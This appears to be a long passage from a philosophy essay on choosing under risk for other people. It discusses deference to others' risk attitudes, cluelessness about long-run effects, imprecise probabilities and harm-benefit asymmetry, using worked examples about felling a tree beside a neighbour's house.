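One argument for deferring to a person's attitude to risk is that it helps determine which gambles are in their interest. Another is that respect for autonomy requires us to choose as they would. Makins (2023) uses both arguments in *Patients, doctors and risk attitudes*. In his example, a doctor does not know whether a patient has a mostly harmless condition or a severe and disabling one. A drug cures only the severe condition but has unpleasant side effects in everyone. Giving it is the safer option, and a cautious patient might want it even if withholding it had the higher expected value. Makins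 argues that doctors who already defer to patients about how bad the side effects are should also defer to them about the risk.

Luc Bovens disagrees. As Thoma reports, he thinks it reasonable to choose more cautiously for other people than they would for themselves, even when those people are fully informed and rational. He appeals to the responsibility we feel when we choose for someone else, and to how we would feel if the choice went badly. Thoma replies that if this leaves the attitude to risk up to the decision-maker, it is unclear why she may be more cautious than the other person but not more daring.

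Suppose a doctor gives Treatment 2 to a patient who would have chosen Treatment 1, and the patient is lucky and loses no years of life. Whether the doctor has failed her in any way depends on what an attitude to risk is. If her caution was only a way to secure years of life, she got everything she wanted. But she may also care about the chances themselves and not want to live through a gamble with 18 years of her life. In that case the doctor imposed something she disliked, whatever the outcome.

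Buchak regards attitudes to risk as methods of pursuing a person's good. Thoma points out that, on this view, the patient's good is no reason to defer to the patient's own attitude to risk, because any reasonable attitude is a way of pursuing the same good. Respect for autonomy might still be a reason to defer, but not every habit deserves respect. Thoma's example is a shopper who always takes the left of two identical lettuces and is not wronged if someone hands him the one on the right. Caution may be a more important part of someone's character than such a habit, but a cautious person could still be glad to have a bolder representative.

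Makins replies that even if caution is not a desire, people can have desires about it. Some habitually cautious patients wish they were braver, and some gamblers dislike their recklessness. He thinks doctors should defer to the attitude a patient endorses on reflection, not simply to the one the patient's choices reveal. This also answers the objection that deference would sometimes mean copying a trait the patient regrets. But many patients have never considered how cautious they would like to be, which leaves their doctors with much less to defer to.

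Ana's position differs from a doctor's because felling the tree would not normally be Ben's choice. Thoma suggests that the duty to defer may be stronger for someone who chooses on another person's behalf than for someone whose own choice affects that person. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, go further and see little reason to consider other people's attitudes to risk at all, except perhaps when the person choosing is a legal proxy or an elected representative.

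### When the other person's attitude is unknown

Ana probably does not know how Ben feels about risk. Under Buchak's Risk Principle, we should use a person's own attitude to risk if we know it, and otherwise assume the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable.

In *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, Mogensen (2022) retells a case Buchak uses to support her view on choosing for others. An acquaintance has either a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle, and you can apply heat or ice. Heat would cure a spasm completely but cause intense pain in a pulled muscle. Ice would leave moderate pain from a spasm and only mild pain from a pulled muscle. Buchak thinks you should use ice unless a pulled muscle is very unlikely.

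She suggests that caring five times as much about the worse half of the possible outcomes as about the better half is within reason, but close to the limit. That weighting makes r(0.5) equal to 1/6. If r is a power of p, it is roughly p to the power of 2.58, and Ben's prospect is worth about −45. The total is then about −15, so the principle favours leaving the tree, at least if Ana may simply add her own gain.

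Buchak argues in defence that no reasonable person could fault us for being too cautious on their behalf, within reasonable limits, whereas some could fault us for taking too much risk. Thoma objects that Buchak does not say what justifies this asymmetry. A risk-taking patient who was given ice for a spasm might well complain that heat would have cured him. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh write that Buchak concedes the asymmetry looks unprincipled, and that only our intuitions about cases seem to support it.

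They mention two other even-handed rules. We could average the reasonable attitudes, or rank one option above another only if it is better under every reasonable attitude. The second rule would give Ana no answer, because felling the tree is better under risk neutrality and leaving it is better under strong caution.

Buchak later offered another justification, in which a risky choice for someone is treated as a choice between that person's possible future selves. If Ana fells the tree, one possible Ben enjoys his kitchen and another misses his shade, and concern for the worse-off Ben favours caution. Thoma replies that this reasoning should apply just as much when we know that Ben is willing to take risks, yet Buchak's principle implies that we should then take the risk.

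Buchak (2026) developed the connection in a conference talk in July, arguing that making a risky choice for another person is closely tied to distributing benefits and burdens across people. She argued that this gives a general form of principle that applies whether or not we know that person's attitude to risk, and described several versions, including one she prefers. A single framework is a better starting point for answering Thoma than a separate default for unknown attitudes. But it makes the case for caution depend on how we should share benefits between people, which is just as controversial. For instance, Weithman (2025), in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, criticises her use of a version of the equal-chance assumption behind Harsanyi's impartial observer.

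Other philosophers ask whether caution is the right default for people who are badly off. According to Thoma, Hecht allows us to take risks for others if a gamble might lift them above the level of a minimally decent life. Suppose a charity can give a family either a secure income just below that level, which guarantees that they stay below it, or an even chance of a much better income. Jonker, by contrast, thinks the vulnerability of people affected by development policy is an especially strong reason for caution. Hecht and Jonker may be thinking of different dangers, since a family that is only just managing has a great deal to lose from a failed gamble, while one already below the threshold may have more to gain.

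Pettigrew extends the cautious approach to groups. A lead hiker has to decide whether a roped party should climb on in bad weather. She cannot consult the others, but she knows that a few of them are cautious enough to want to go down. Pettigrew thinks she should take the party down, because a person who chooses for a group should use a weighted average of its members' risk functions, with more weight on those of the cautious members. If one hiker has r(p) = p² with a weight of 2/3 and another has r(p) = p with a weight of 1/3, the group's function gives an even chance (p = 0.5) a value of 2/3 × 0.25 + 1/3 × 0.5, or about 0.33.

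Kowalczyk and Venkatesh explain the same intuition more simply by saying that the leader should not expose people to a serious risk of harm they have not agreed to. This also fits cases that are awkward for Pettigrew. It seems fine to give someone a raffle ticket instead of its equivalent in cash, even though they might be cautious, but Pettigrew can allow this only by limiting his rule to possible harms. It also seems fine to perform a risky but promising operation on a patient who has consented, even if we don't know how that patient feels about risk in general. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh do not claim that there is such a duty to avoid harm, only that it explains the intuitions better. If they are right, Ana should worry that Ben might lose 80 without having agreed to the risk, and she need not guess how cautious he is.

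### Options that are sure to turn out worse

Deference faces a further problem when a choice affects several people. The philosopher Simon Blessenohl showed in 2020 that deference can require choosing an option that is sure to turn out worse than another. We can apply a simple illustration from Mogensen's 2022 paper to Ana and Ben. Both have the risk function r(p) = p², and a coin toss would give one of them 11 and the other nothing.

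| | Heads | Tails | Value of the prospect to each | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave things as they are | Ana 5, Ben 5 | Ana 5, Ben 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Toss the coin | Ana 11, Ben 0 | Ana 0, Ben 11 | 2.75 | 11 |

The toss is worth 0 + 0.25×11 = 2.75 to Ana and the same to Ben, so both would rather leave things as they are. Yet total welfare after the toss would be 11 whichever way the coin fell, which is more than the total if they get what they both prefer.

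An egalitarian could reply that 11 and 0 is not better than 5 and 5. To answer, we need a case where both options lead to the same amount of inequality. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh give such a case, with two policies under which people swap places. In the version below, Plan A also makes Ana slightly worse off.

| | 1% chance | 1% chance | 98% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | Ana 9.95, Ben 50 | Ana 9.95, Ben 0 | Ana 9.95, Ben 0 |
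| Plan B | Ana 50, Ben 10 | Ana 0, Ben 10 | Ana 10, Ben 0 |

Ana prefers Plan A because it guarantees her 9.95, while her caution makes Plan B worth only about 9.81 to her. Ben is unlikely to get anything under either plan. He also prefers Plan A, because its 1 per cent chance of 50 (0.0001×50 = 0.005) is worth slightly more to him than Plan B's 2 per cent chance of 10 (0.0004×10 = 0.004).

But whatever happens, Plan A gives the two people the same amounts as Plan B, except that one amount is 9.95 instead of 10. If it doesn't matter who gets which amount, and taking 0.05 from someone without benefiting anyone makes things worse, Plan A is sure to turn out worse. So we must either override both people's preference or choose the plan we know will turn out worse.

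The earlier objections to the ex ante Pareto principle do not apply here. Ana and Ben agree on the probabilities, unlike the neighbours who disagreed about the wind, and neither plan makes the results more equal in any way that matters. In *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance*, Nebel (2020) argues that Buchak's theory of distribution faces a related problem, because it recommends some choices that violate rational people's unanimous preferences and others that guarantee a worse distribution.

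Kowalczyk and Venkatesh think the most promising solution is to deny that people's preferences about risk show what is in their interest. On this view, Ana and Ben may rationally prefer Plan A, but it is not better for them, so someone who wants to benefit them can choose Plan B. Pettigrew would also allow us to override such preferences, because he applies the group's risk function to the total welfare in each outcome. In the coin case, that total is certain, so caution makes no difference and we should toss the coin.

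Mogensen (2024), in the published version of his paper, objects that this hardly counts as respecting their attitudes. Replying to a draft, Pettigrew had argued that we have to justify to people only the risk function we use, not the choice. The probabilities may come from our evidence and the values from our theory of what is good. Mogensen answers with a case like the two plans, but without the small loss. Total welfare is then the same under both options whatever happens, so any risk function would permit the option that both people reject. Telling them that we had used their own risk function would hardly satisfy them.

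Cibinel (2022), in *Risk Attitudes and Justifiability to Each*, proposes judging a choice by the complaints people could make afterwards. As Pettigrew explains the proposal in *What to do when a transformative experience might change your attitudes to risk*, you have a legitimate complaint only if you would have chosen differently and would in fact have been better off. The complaint is as strong as the difference in utility. In the coin case, neither Ana nor Ben can complain if we leave things as they are, since both wanted that, but if we toss the coin, the loser has a complaint of 5. Cibinel assumes that an option without possible complaints is preferable to one with some, so we should not toss the coin, and we should choose Plan A. He accepts that a choice can be right even though it is sure to lead to a worse result.

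Mogensen points out that consequentialists cannot give this answer, because they think that only the value of outcomes matters. Someone who chooses Plan A must care about something else, such as being able to justify the choice to each person.

Pettigrew finds a different difficulty with complaints, because the choice may change people's attitudes to risk. A cautious patient has a 1/4 chance of one illness and a 3/4 chance of another. The safe treatment gives her a utility of 10 in the first case and 7 in the second, and the risky one gives 2 and 10. With r(p) = p², she prefers the safe treatment (7.19 against 6.5). But suppose she will become neutral about risk if the safe treatment works only partly. She will then wish she had taken the risky one, whose expected utility is higher (8 against 7.75).

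The safe treatment then has a 3/4 chance of leading to a complaint of 3, and the risky one has a 1/4 chance of leading to a complaint of 8. If we weigh these complaints neutrally, the risky treatment is slightly better, with an expected complaint of 2 against 2.25. If we weigh them with r(p) = p², the safe one is better, with a risk-weighted complaint of about 2.8 against 3.5. To compare the complaints, we again have to decide how cautious to be.

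### People who may never exist

Nobody can know how people born in two hundred years will feel about risk, so Buchak argues that we should be very cautious in decisions that affect them most. She uses this to defend strong action on climate change. Pettigrew draws a different conclusion from a similar principle. Humanity's survival could turn out wonderfully or terribly, and in his simplified model, someone who is cautious enough and wants to maximise total welfare should prefer voluntary extinction. He takes this as a reason to distrust arguments that set priorities by combining theories of value and choice in this way. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh reply that even an extremely cautious person would favour directly reducing the risk of a terrible future, for example by preventing permanent totalitarianism.

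Mogensen objects to extending the default of caution from one person to future generations. The default rests on the idea that we should be able to justify a risk to each person who faces it. For a group, he argues, this means working out what the prospect is worth to each person and then combining the results. But climate policy affects who will be born. Someone who would exist only in some outcomes has no level of welfare in the others, so we cannot calculate what the whole prospect is worth to her.

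The same is true of her expected welfare, but a risk-neutral decision-maker can avoid the problem by adding up everyone's welfare within each outcome and then averaging the totals. For a fixed group, this gives the same answer as starting with each person. A cautious decision-maker could also start with the totals, but as the coin toss showed, this can override what every person in the group prefers, which conflicts with the idea that justified the caution.

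We could count non-existence as a welfare of zero, but Mogensen does not find it credible that people who never exist have a level of welfare. Alternatively, for each possible population, we could work out what a prospect is worth to each person if that population exists, add up these values, and then apply the risk function across the possible populations. He shows that this method can make a prospect look worse just because it includes an extra life worth living.

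In his example, there are three equally likely cases and everyone has r(p) = p². At first, each case has a different population, with total welfare of 4, 10 and 10. The value of the prospect is then 4 + (2/3)²×6 = 6.67. The third case then gains a person with a welfare of 1, who already exists in the second case with a welfare of 0. The second and third cases now have the same population, so the method combines them. Two people each have an even chance of 10 or 0, worth 2.5 to each, and the added person has an even chance of 1 or 0, worth 0.25. These sum to 5.25, so the value of the whole prospect falls to about 4.56.

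The remaining option is to consider only the attitudes to risk of people who are certain to exist. Mogensen finds this reasonable, and it would cover Ben, who exists whether or not Ana fells the tree. But it makes other people's attitudes to risk largely irrelevant to decisions about the distant future, where almost nobody is certain to exist.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh add that a choice can affect which attitudes future people will have. A woman can have a child in her turbulent twenties, who will have an even chance of a very happy or a very unhappy life and will grow up cautious. Or she can wait until her settled thirties and have a different child, who is certain to have a merely satisfied life and will grow up to love risk. The first child's caution would favour having waited, while the second child's love of risk would favour having gone ahead. Under a rule of deferring to the people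 her choice affects, whichever choice she made would therefore be wrong.

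## What if one cannot tell whether an action does more good than harm?

Felling the tree will affect more people than Ana and Ben. The tree surgeon's van may delay a driver for a few seconds, the driver may then meet someone she would otherwise have missed, and the consequences could spread for centuries. Nobody can trace them, but together they may matter far more than the light in Ben's kitchen. Some philosophers think this leaves Ana clueless, meaning she cannot tell which of her options has the better consequences overall, even in expectation.

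### Unknown effects that could go either way

James Lenman pressed this worry in 2000. In *Cluelessness*, Greaves explains it with the example of someone who stops to help an old woman across a road. The pause changes other people's journeys by a few seconds. Some of those people would have conceived a child that day, and even this short delay will almost certainly change which child they have. Everything that child does depends partly on the decision to help.

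Greaves argues that a change in who is born leads to more such changes in every later generation, so the effects of an action do not fade with time, contrary to what some philosophers have suggested. We also cannot count on the good and bad effects to cancel out. If 10,000 independent effects each add or subtract one unit at random, the sum will on average be about 80 units away from zero, and this average distance grows with the square root of the number of effects. Greaves concludes that we can never be much more than 50 per cent confident that one act will in fact turn out better than another.

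Greaves thinks we can still use the expected-value rule. For every story in which helping the old woman leads to a murderous dictator in the twenty-second century, there is an equally plausible story in which not helping her does. If we give both the same probability, the possible dictator lowers the expected value of both options by the same amount, so the difference between them does not change. Ana can treat the delayed driver the same way, so her original total of +16 still stands. Greaves calls this kind of uncertainty simple cluelessness and does not think it is a real problem.

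Lenman objects to the step from "no evidence either way" to "equal probabilities", which philosophers call the principle of indifference. Suppose you know only that I am about to take a book from a shelf. The principle gives red a probability of ½ if you divide the possibilities into red and not red, but 1/10 if you divide them into ten colours. Greaves accepts that the unrestricted principle is false, but she thinks rejecting all such reasoning goes too far. We use it for a coin we know nothing about, and medical statisticians often start from an even spread of probabilities. Her reply works well for the driver, because the rival stories match in every detail except which of Ana's choices comes first.

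### Reasons on both sides

Greaves uses the term "complex cluelessness" for cases where we have some reason to think that the unforeseen effects of one act would tend to be much better than those of another, some reason to think they would tend to be much worse, and no clear way to weigh these reasons against each other. Her main example is a charity that hands out bednets against malaria. Evaluators estimate how many deaths of young children the nets prevent. But a child who survives also adds to the population and may have children later, and lower child mortality affects how many children families choose to have. There are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad. Emily Clough has also raised the concern that outside funding may make governments less inclined to provide health care and citizens less inclined to demand it.

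These arguments have no exact counterparts for the opposite conclusion, so the reasoning about the old woman does not apply. Inconclusive arguments do not by themselves justify giving a claim and its denial equal probabilities.

Greaves points out that decisions about which job to take, what degree to study for or whether to have children have the same structure as donors' decisions, yet most people make them without feeling paralysed. She suggests that either donors worry too much about cluelessness or their unease has some other source.

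Ana can face this problem even if she considers only Ben. Last winter he complained that his rooms were dark, but his sister says he loves the tree. Ana does not know how seriously he meant the complaint or how well his sister knows him. Suppose, for simplicity, that he will either gain 20 or lose 80.

### The tree with a range of probabilities

If the evidence does not support any single probability, Ana can use imprecise probabilities, which are a set of probability assignments instead of one. Suppose her evidence is compatible with any chance of a loss from 0.3 to 0.7. If p is that chance, the expected total for felling the tree is

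30 + 20(1 − p) − 80p = 50 − 100p

| Chance that Ben loses 80 | Expected effect on Ben | Ana | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −10 | +30 | +20 |
| 0.5 | −30 | +30 | 0 |
| 0.7 | −50 | +30 | −20 |

Felling is better if p is below 0.5 and worse if it is above. The range does not mean that Ana thinks every value of p in it is equally likely. If she did, she would have an exact probability, 0.5, and felling would be just as good as leaving the tree.

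Should she have an exact probability? Clifton, in *You probably already like imprecise probabilities*, imagines asking a friend about the chance of rain tomorrow and hearing "0.50496847". The answer sounds silly because no evidence about tomorrow's weather could support so many digits. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp*, nevertheless argues that perfectly rational people always have exact probabilities, using a variant of a well-known argument about series of bets.

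Ana's range could lead her to turn down a sure gain. Suppose someone offers her a bet that pays 15 if Ben would lose from the felling and costs her 10 if he would gain. They then offer her the opposite bet, which pays 15 if he would gain and costs 10 if he would lose. The expected value of each bet runs from −2.5 to +7.5, so it seems that she may refuse each of them. But if she took both, she would be sure to gain 5. With any exact probability, at least one of the bets would have a positive expected value, so she would not refuse both.

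This is a good reason for Ana to consider the two bets together if she knows both are coming, but a weaker reason for her to invent an exact probability. If she does not know about the second bet when she refuses the first, she has not knowingly passed up a sure gain, and she can still take that refusal into account when she decides about the second.

### What Ana may do if the probabilities disagree

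One response is that it is indeterminate what Ana ought to do. If felling the tree were better on every probability in her range, then she definitely ought to fell it. Since it is better on some and worse on others, there is no fact about whether felling is permitted. This response doesn't help her choose, but Greaves tentatively finds it the best explanation of why such choices feel so uncomfortable, because Ana has to do something definite although no option is definitely permitted or forbidden.

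A more permissive rule allows any option unless some other option has a higher expected value under every probability in the range. Ana may then fell the tree or leave it. Greaves objects that this makes Ana too much like Buridan's ass, the donkey in the story that starved between two equally good piles of hay. The sensible thing for the donkey to do is pick either pile, and most people would do so without unease. Ana could answer that feeling uneasy about a choice does not show that it is wrong.

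Andreas Mogensen's more serious worry is that the rule permits nearly everything once we count long-run effects. Suppose one donation does 100 units more good than another as far as we can foresee. Depending on which reasonable probabilities we use, the unforeseen effects could change the expected difference by up to 1,000 in either direction, so it ranges from −900 to +1,100. The rule then permits either donation. It would also permit either of almost any two actions with large and disputed effects, including some that seem plainly wasteful.

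An opposite rule allows an option only if no alternative has a higher expected value under any of the probabilities. It would forbid Ana to fell the tree and also forbid her to leave it, so it would not help her choose.

A cautious person might instead pick the option whose lowest expected value is highest. Felling the tree could be as bad as −20 and leaving it is worth 0, so under this rule Ana should leave it. But this rule uses only the lowest value in each option's range. If p could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.51, felling would be worth between +20 and −1, and she would still have to leave the tree.

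A cruder version of this rule compares the worst possible outcomes and ignores probabilities. Bales, Cohen and Handfield, in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, call that version absurdly extreme. They point out that the outcome you fear most could happen whichever option you choose, in which case the rule ranks the options equally. Using the lowest expected value avoids this problem, because it weights a remote disaster by its low probability. But the result still depends on how sure Ana is about the alternative. If the tree might fall on Ben's roof, so that leaving it was worth between −25 and +5, the cautious rule would favour felling.

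The permissive rule seems the most reasonable of these for a choice like Ana's, where the range is fairly narrow and more evidence could reduce it. If she learned that the chance of a loss was between 0.3 and 0.45, felling would be worth at least +5 and all of the rules would favour it. Mogensen's worry is much harder to answer for choices whose effects reach far into the future, because evidence gathered within anyone's lifetime is unlikely to narrow the range enough.

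### Why a small improvement may not settle the choice

Suppose a timber merchant offers Ana a small sum for the logs, worth 1 to her. If the chance of a loss were exactly 0.5, felling the tree and leaving it would be equally good without the offer, so the offer would make felling better. But with the range of probabilities, the total for felling runs from +21 to −19, so she still cannot rank the two options. The offer would have to be worth at least 20 to ensure that felling was never the worse option.

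The money does settle some choices. If Ana has decided to fell the tree, she should sell the logs rather than throw them away. Selling is better by 1 at every probability, even though the range for felling and selling overlaps with the range for felling alone.

People can also be unable to rank outcomes even when they know exactly what will happen. Bales and colleagues imagine that you can save either your mother from a flood or your father from an avalanche, and you do not prefer either. You then remember that the government offers free grief counselling to relatives of flood victims, so you would get it if you saved your father. The counselling makes that outcome slightly better than it would otherwise be, but it does not give you sufficient reason to save him instead of her. If the two original outcomes had been exactly equal in value, the counselling would have been sufficient reason.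 The same is true of trivial choices. Someone who cannot decide between a picnic and bowling need not go bowling just because the tram fare to the picnic has gone up by ten cents.

Caspar Hare's *Take the Sugar* (2010) describes a harder case. You cannot rank two items, A and B, and a small bonus to either would not change that. Someone tosses a coin to decide which item goes in which of two closed boxes, then adds a dollar to the right-hand box. It seems that you must take the right-hand box, because each box is equally likely to contain A or B and only that one has a dollar in it. Yet if you could look inside, you would see either A and the dollar in the right-hand box and B in the left, or B and the dollar in the right-hand box and A in the left. You would have no preference in either case, so it also seems that you may take the left-hand box.

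Hare leans towards requiring the box with the dollar. He proposes filling in your missing preferences in every consistent way, and permitting an option only if it has the highest expected utility under at least one of them. However we fill them in, A with a dollar is better than A alone and B with a dollar is better than B alone, so the right-hand box always has the highest expected utility.

Bales and colleagues disagree. They hold that you may choose an option if, whatever the facts turn out to be, its result is no worse than the alternative's. The left-hand box passes this test. They also deny that you can count the dollar as a separate reason. Suppose the boxes contain vouchers for a shop selling suits and a shop selling casual clothes. If the coin lands heads, the casual voucher is in the left-hand box, and each box also gets a free suit. If it lands tails, the vouchers are swapped and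 there are no suits. You would much prefer the casual voucher with a suit to anything else, and only the left-hand box can contain both. But if you counted the items separately, both boxes would have the same chances of each voucher and of a suit, so you would wrongly choose the right-hand box for its extra dollar.

This is a good objection to counting the dollar separately, but it does not apply to Hare's own rule, which compares whole outcomes. Bales and colleagues also object that if A goes into the right-hand box only when a die lands on six, under the rule you may take either box, so your duty to take the dollar ends as soon as the chances are uneven. Hare could answer that the boxes then offer different things. This dispute does not affect Ana's choice about the logs, because felling the tree and leaving it do not give her equal chances of the same outcomes.

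A person who cannot rank some options may also lose money through a series of trades. She swaps A for B, pays ten cents to exchange B for a slightly better version, swaps that for A, and starts again. Bales and colleagues leave this problem open but suggest she could avoid it by sticking to a plan or considering her past choices.

### Effects nobody has thought of

A shopper gives up beef to spare animals and eats chicken instead. Later she realizes that one cow provides as much meat as many chickens, so more animals now die for her meals. She could not have given this effect a probability before she thought of it. Unawareness means not having thought of a possible effect at all, or having an idea of it that is too vague to evaluate.

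DiGiovanni (2025), in *Should you go with your best guess?*, asks whether we should always judge one outcome to be more likely than another, less likely, or exactly as likely, or whether we should sometimes suspend judgement. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, applies the question to people who want to do good impartially, counting everyone who will ever be affected. The argument has three premises:

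1. To prefer one action to another on impartial grounds, we need reason to expect that an idealised version of ourselves, who could take every possible consequence into account, would give it a higher expected value.
2. If we understand the consequences too coarsely, we have no such reason.
3. We do understand them that coarsely, whichever two actions we compare.

If the premises are true, impartial concern for all consequences never justifies preferring one action to another.

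DiGiovanni argues that not knowing whether the effects we have not thought of are good or bad is no reason to treat them as exactly balanced. If so, we cannot set them aside, as we did with the delayed driver, because they seem as likely to be good as bad. Discovering one of these effects should also change what we expect the others to be. The shopper who had overlooked the chickens might reasonably suspect that she has overlooked other harms of the same kind.

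Other critics think we should act on our best guess, since it is probably at least slightly better than a random one. But a best guess is still precise. If Ana's evidence is compatible with any chance of a loss from 0.3 to 0.7, she has no more reason to choose 0.45 than 0.55, but her decision depends on which she chooses. Leaving out the number does not help, because she would still have to decide whether the chance is above or below 0.5. DiGiovanni adds that we have no direct evidence that our intuitions about the whole future are accurate. They may reflect which possibilities happened to occur to us.

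However, we rely on rough guesses all the time. Someone who cooks an unfamiliar recipe may have overlooked a way in which it could kill a guest, but nobody thinks she should suspend judgement about whether the meal will do more good than harm. DiGiovanni answers that a comparison is unjustified only if it depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details. The cook's guess does not depend on such choices, because we understand cooking well and have done it safely many times. Ana also knows a lot about light and shade, so she can often judge how felling a tree will affect her neighbours, even if she cannot judge its effects on the rest of history.

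The debate continues. In June 2026, Tremlett and Aldred (2026), in *Announcing*, invited critiques of DiGiovanni's essays and offered up to $50,000 for a truly exceptional one. The selected entries were discussed in August, during the EA Forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026). One entry, *The Train to Arbitraryland*, objects that it is unclear where our understanding becomes too coarse for us to trust a best guess. That is true, but an unclear boundary can still have clear cases on both sides. Another, *Start with Reasons, Not Global Welfare*, accepts that unawareness is a serious problem but recommends starting with the reasons for and against particular actions rather than with the expected welfare of the whole world.

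DiGiovanni does not conclude that nothing we do matters. We can still have reasons to be honest or compassionate that do not depend on the total consequences. Some people propose setting aside the consequences they are clueless about and deciding by the rest. Ana could then ignore the far future and think about her neighbour. But the proposal needs some limit. If Ana could set aside any effect she cannot weigh, she could also ignore the effect on Ben in the example with the range, and fell the tree simply because she gains 30.

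### Does giving up meat help animals?

People who give up factory-farmed meat usually hope that fewer animals will suffer as a result. Nath (2021), in *Individual Responsibility, Large-Scale Harms, and Radical Uncertainty*, describes and then disputes the usual argument for expecting this. According to that argument, a single purchase almost never changes what a producer does, but it has a small chance of causing a large change. If a producer adjusts its output only when sales shift by 100,000 chickens, a shopper who buys one chicken fewer has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing that adjustment and sparing 100,000 birds. The expected effect is 0.00001 × 100,000 = 1 bird, the same as if every purchase changed output by one bird.

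The real figure is probably lower. If demand falls, the price may fall too, and other people then buy more. Restaurants and supermarkets may also keep their orders the same despite a small drop in sales. Defenders of the argument accept this but think that even a small reduction in such severe suffering outweighs a slightly less enjoyable dinner.

Nath replies that giving up meat could also increase suffering. A producer that loses customers at home might look for buyers abroad and end up producing more than before. As smoking declined in rich countries, for example, tobacco companies marketed aggressively in poorer ones, and tobacco use rose worldwide. The growth of vegetarianism might also provoke a popular campaign in favour of meat. When people boycotted the restaurant chain Chick-fil-A in 2012 over its chief executive's views on same-sex marriage, a counter-campaign led to record sales.

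One shopper is very unlikely to set off anything like this, but she is also very unlikely to spare 100,000 birds. What matters is which is more likely if she makes any difference at all. Nath compares helping a frail woman across an icy street with taking an experimental drug. A drunk driver might hit the woman, but you know enough about streets to think that you will probably do more good than harm. In the drug case, you are seriously ill and cannot get a test. The drug might save you if you have one disease and kill you if you have another, and you may have no idea which is more likely. Nath calls this radical uncertainty and thinks that giving up meat is an example of it.

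We can express the disagreement as a range of probabilities. Suppose that when the shopper's choice to give up the chicken changes output, it lowers or raises output by 100,000 birds, and let q be the probability that the change is an increase. The expected number of birds she spares is then 1 − 2q. If q is between 0.1 and 0.3, that number is between 0.4 and 0.8, so giving up the chicken is better for the birds. If q could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.6, the number could be anywhere from −0.2 to 0.8, and she cannot tell whether giving up the chicken is better for them.

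Defenders reply that producers normally make less when people buy less, which is a reason to think q is well below 0.5. Nath answers that governments and politics distort the meat market. In 2011, for example, the American government bought $40 million worth of surplus chicken, on top of its usual yearly purchases of about $100 million. Nath also cites a historian who thinks the vast majority of American boycotts have failed.

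Most of this evidence suggests that giving up meat does less good than its defenders hope, not that it does harm. If the government buys the unwanted chickens, the shopper's effect shrinks towards zero but does not become negative. Nath points out that when the expected benefit is very small, even a small risk of great harm could outweigh it. That is correct, but we still need evidence that production is likely enough to increase. The tobacco example involved a decline in smoking across whole countries, and the Chick-fil-A boycott was a public protest. Someone who quietly buys lentils gives counter-campaigners very little to react to. A producer might look for foreign buyers without knowing why its sales had fallen, but production would increase only if it sold more abroad than it had lost at home.

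So the shopper has a reasonable case for giving up the chicken if she considers only the effects on chickens. But raising fewer chickens also means growing less feed, which changes how many wild animals live on the land and what their lives are like. It is much harder to say whether that is good or bad for the wild animals.

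## Is doing nothing the safer choice?

When someone cannot tell whether an action will help or harm other people, doing nothing avoids the possible harm but also gives up the possible benefit. If Ana keeps the tree, Ben loses nothing he has now, and she can still fell it later if she learns more about him. But keeping it leaves her 30 worse off than felling it would, and may deprive Ben of a benefit. To justify keeping the tree by the risk to Ben, she needs some reason to treat his possible loss as more important than an equal gain.

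### Counting harms for more than benefits

Suppose you are driving to rescue five people from a rising tide. You can reach them in time only by taking a narrow path, where you would run over and kill someone who cannot get out of your way. Most people think you must not drive on, even to save five people.

In *The Paralysis Argument*, MacAskill and Mogensen (2019) use this case from Philippa Foot to separate two principles. The doctrine of doing and allowing holds that reasons against doing harm are stronger than reasons against allowing an equal harm. This explains why killing one person can be worse than letting five die. But if you drive on, you also actively save five people, and the doctrine leaves open how much that counts. Following Shelly Kagan, they therefore add a harm–benefit asymmetry, which holds that reasons against harming people are stronger than reasons to benefit people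 by the same amount.

Ana can apply the asymmetry by multiplying Ben's possible loss by a number k greater than 1. (This k has nothing to do with the exchange rate between her units and his, which is again 1.) The expected total for felling the tree is then

30 + 0.5×20 − 0.3×80k = 40 − 24k

Once k exceeds about 1.67, this is negative and she should leave the tree standing.

Foot's case suggests that k is above 5 when lives are at stake. If the same multiplier applied to every small loss, it would stop a lot of building work, because an extension often blocks a little of a neighbour's light. The asymmetry is more plausible for death and injury than for shade. Ana could reasonably set k at 1.2 or 2, and the two values lead to different decisions.

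The asymmetry also favours whatever is already there. If the tree had never existed and Ana could plant a fully grown one, she would lose 30, and Ben would have a 0.5 chance of losing 20 and a 0.3 chance of gaining 80. With k at 2, planting totals −30 − 0.5×40 + 0.3×80 = −26, so she should leave the ground bare. Felling an existing tree totals −8, so she should keep it, even though she is choosing between the same two gardens in both cases.

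### Limits on the chance of violating a right

Some philosophers think no benefit can justify certain harms, so no finite k is high enough. Elizabeth Anscombe, for example, held that it is always wrong to knowingly punish someone for a crime they did not commit. Anyone who accepts such a rule has to decide how it applies when the harm is possible but not certain.

Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, considers three views of how likely an act must be to break a moral rule before it is wrong. If even the smallest risk is enough, almost every act is wrong, because any act might, for instance, break a promise we have forgotten. The rule will almost never apply if it forbids only acts that are certain to break it. On the third view, an act is permissible, given a good enough reason, if its chance of violating someone's rights is below some level, such as 10 per cent.

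A limit of 10 per cent is hard to justify over one of 9, but combining acts creates a worse problem. Suppose Ana wants to fell two trees, one beside Ben's house and one beside Carla's, and each has an independent 6 per cent chance of crashing through the roof. Each felling is within the limit, but the chance of damaging at least one roof is 1 − 0.94², or about 11.6 per cent, so felling both is over it. Ana may therefore fell either tree, whatever she does about the other, but she may not fell both.

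Frank Jackson and Michael Smith raised this problem in 2006 with a case that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes. Two skiers are each about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and you can save each group only by shooting the skier. You may do this if the skier is acting on purpose, but never if the skier is unaware of the danger. If each shot counts as a separate act, you may fire both. But a single bullet that would hit both skiers carries the combined risk of killing someone who is unaware, and it is hard to believe that you may kill them with two bullets but not with one.

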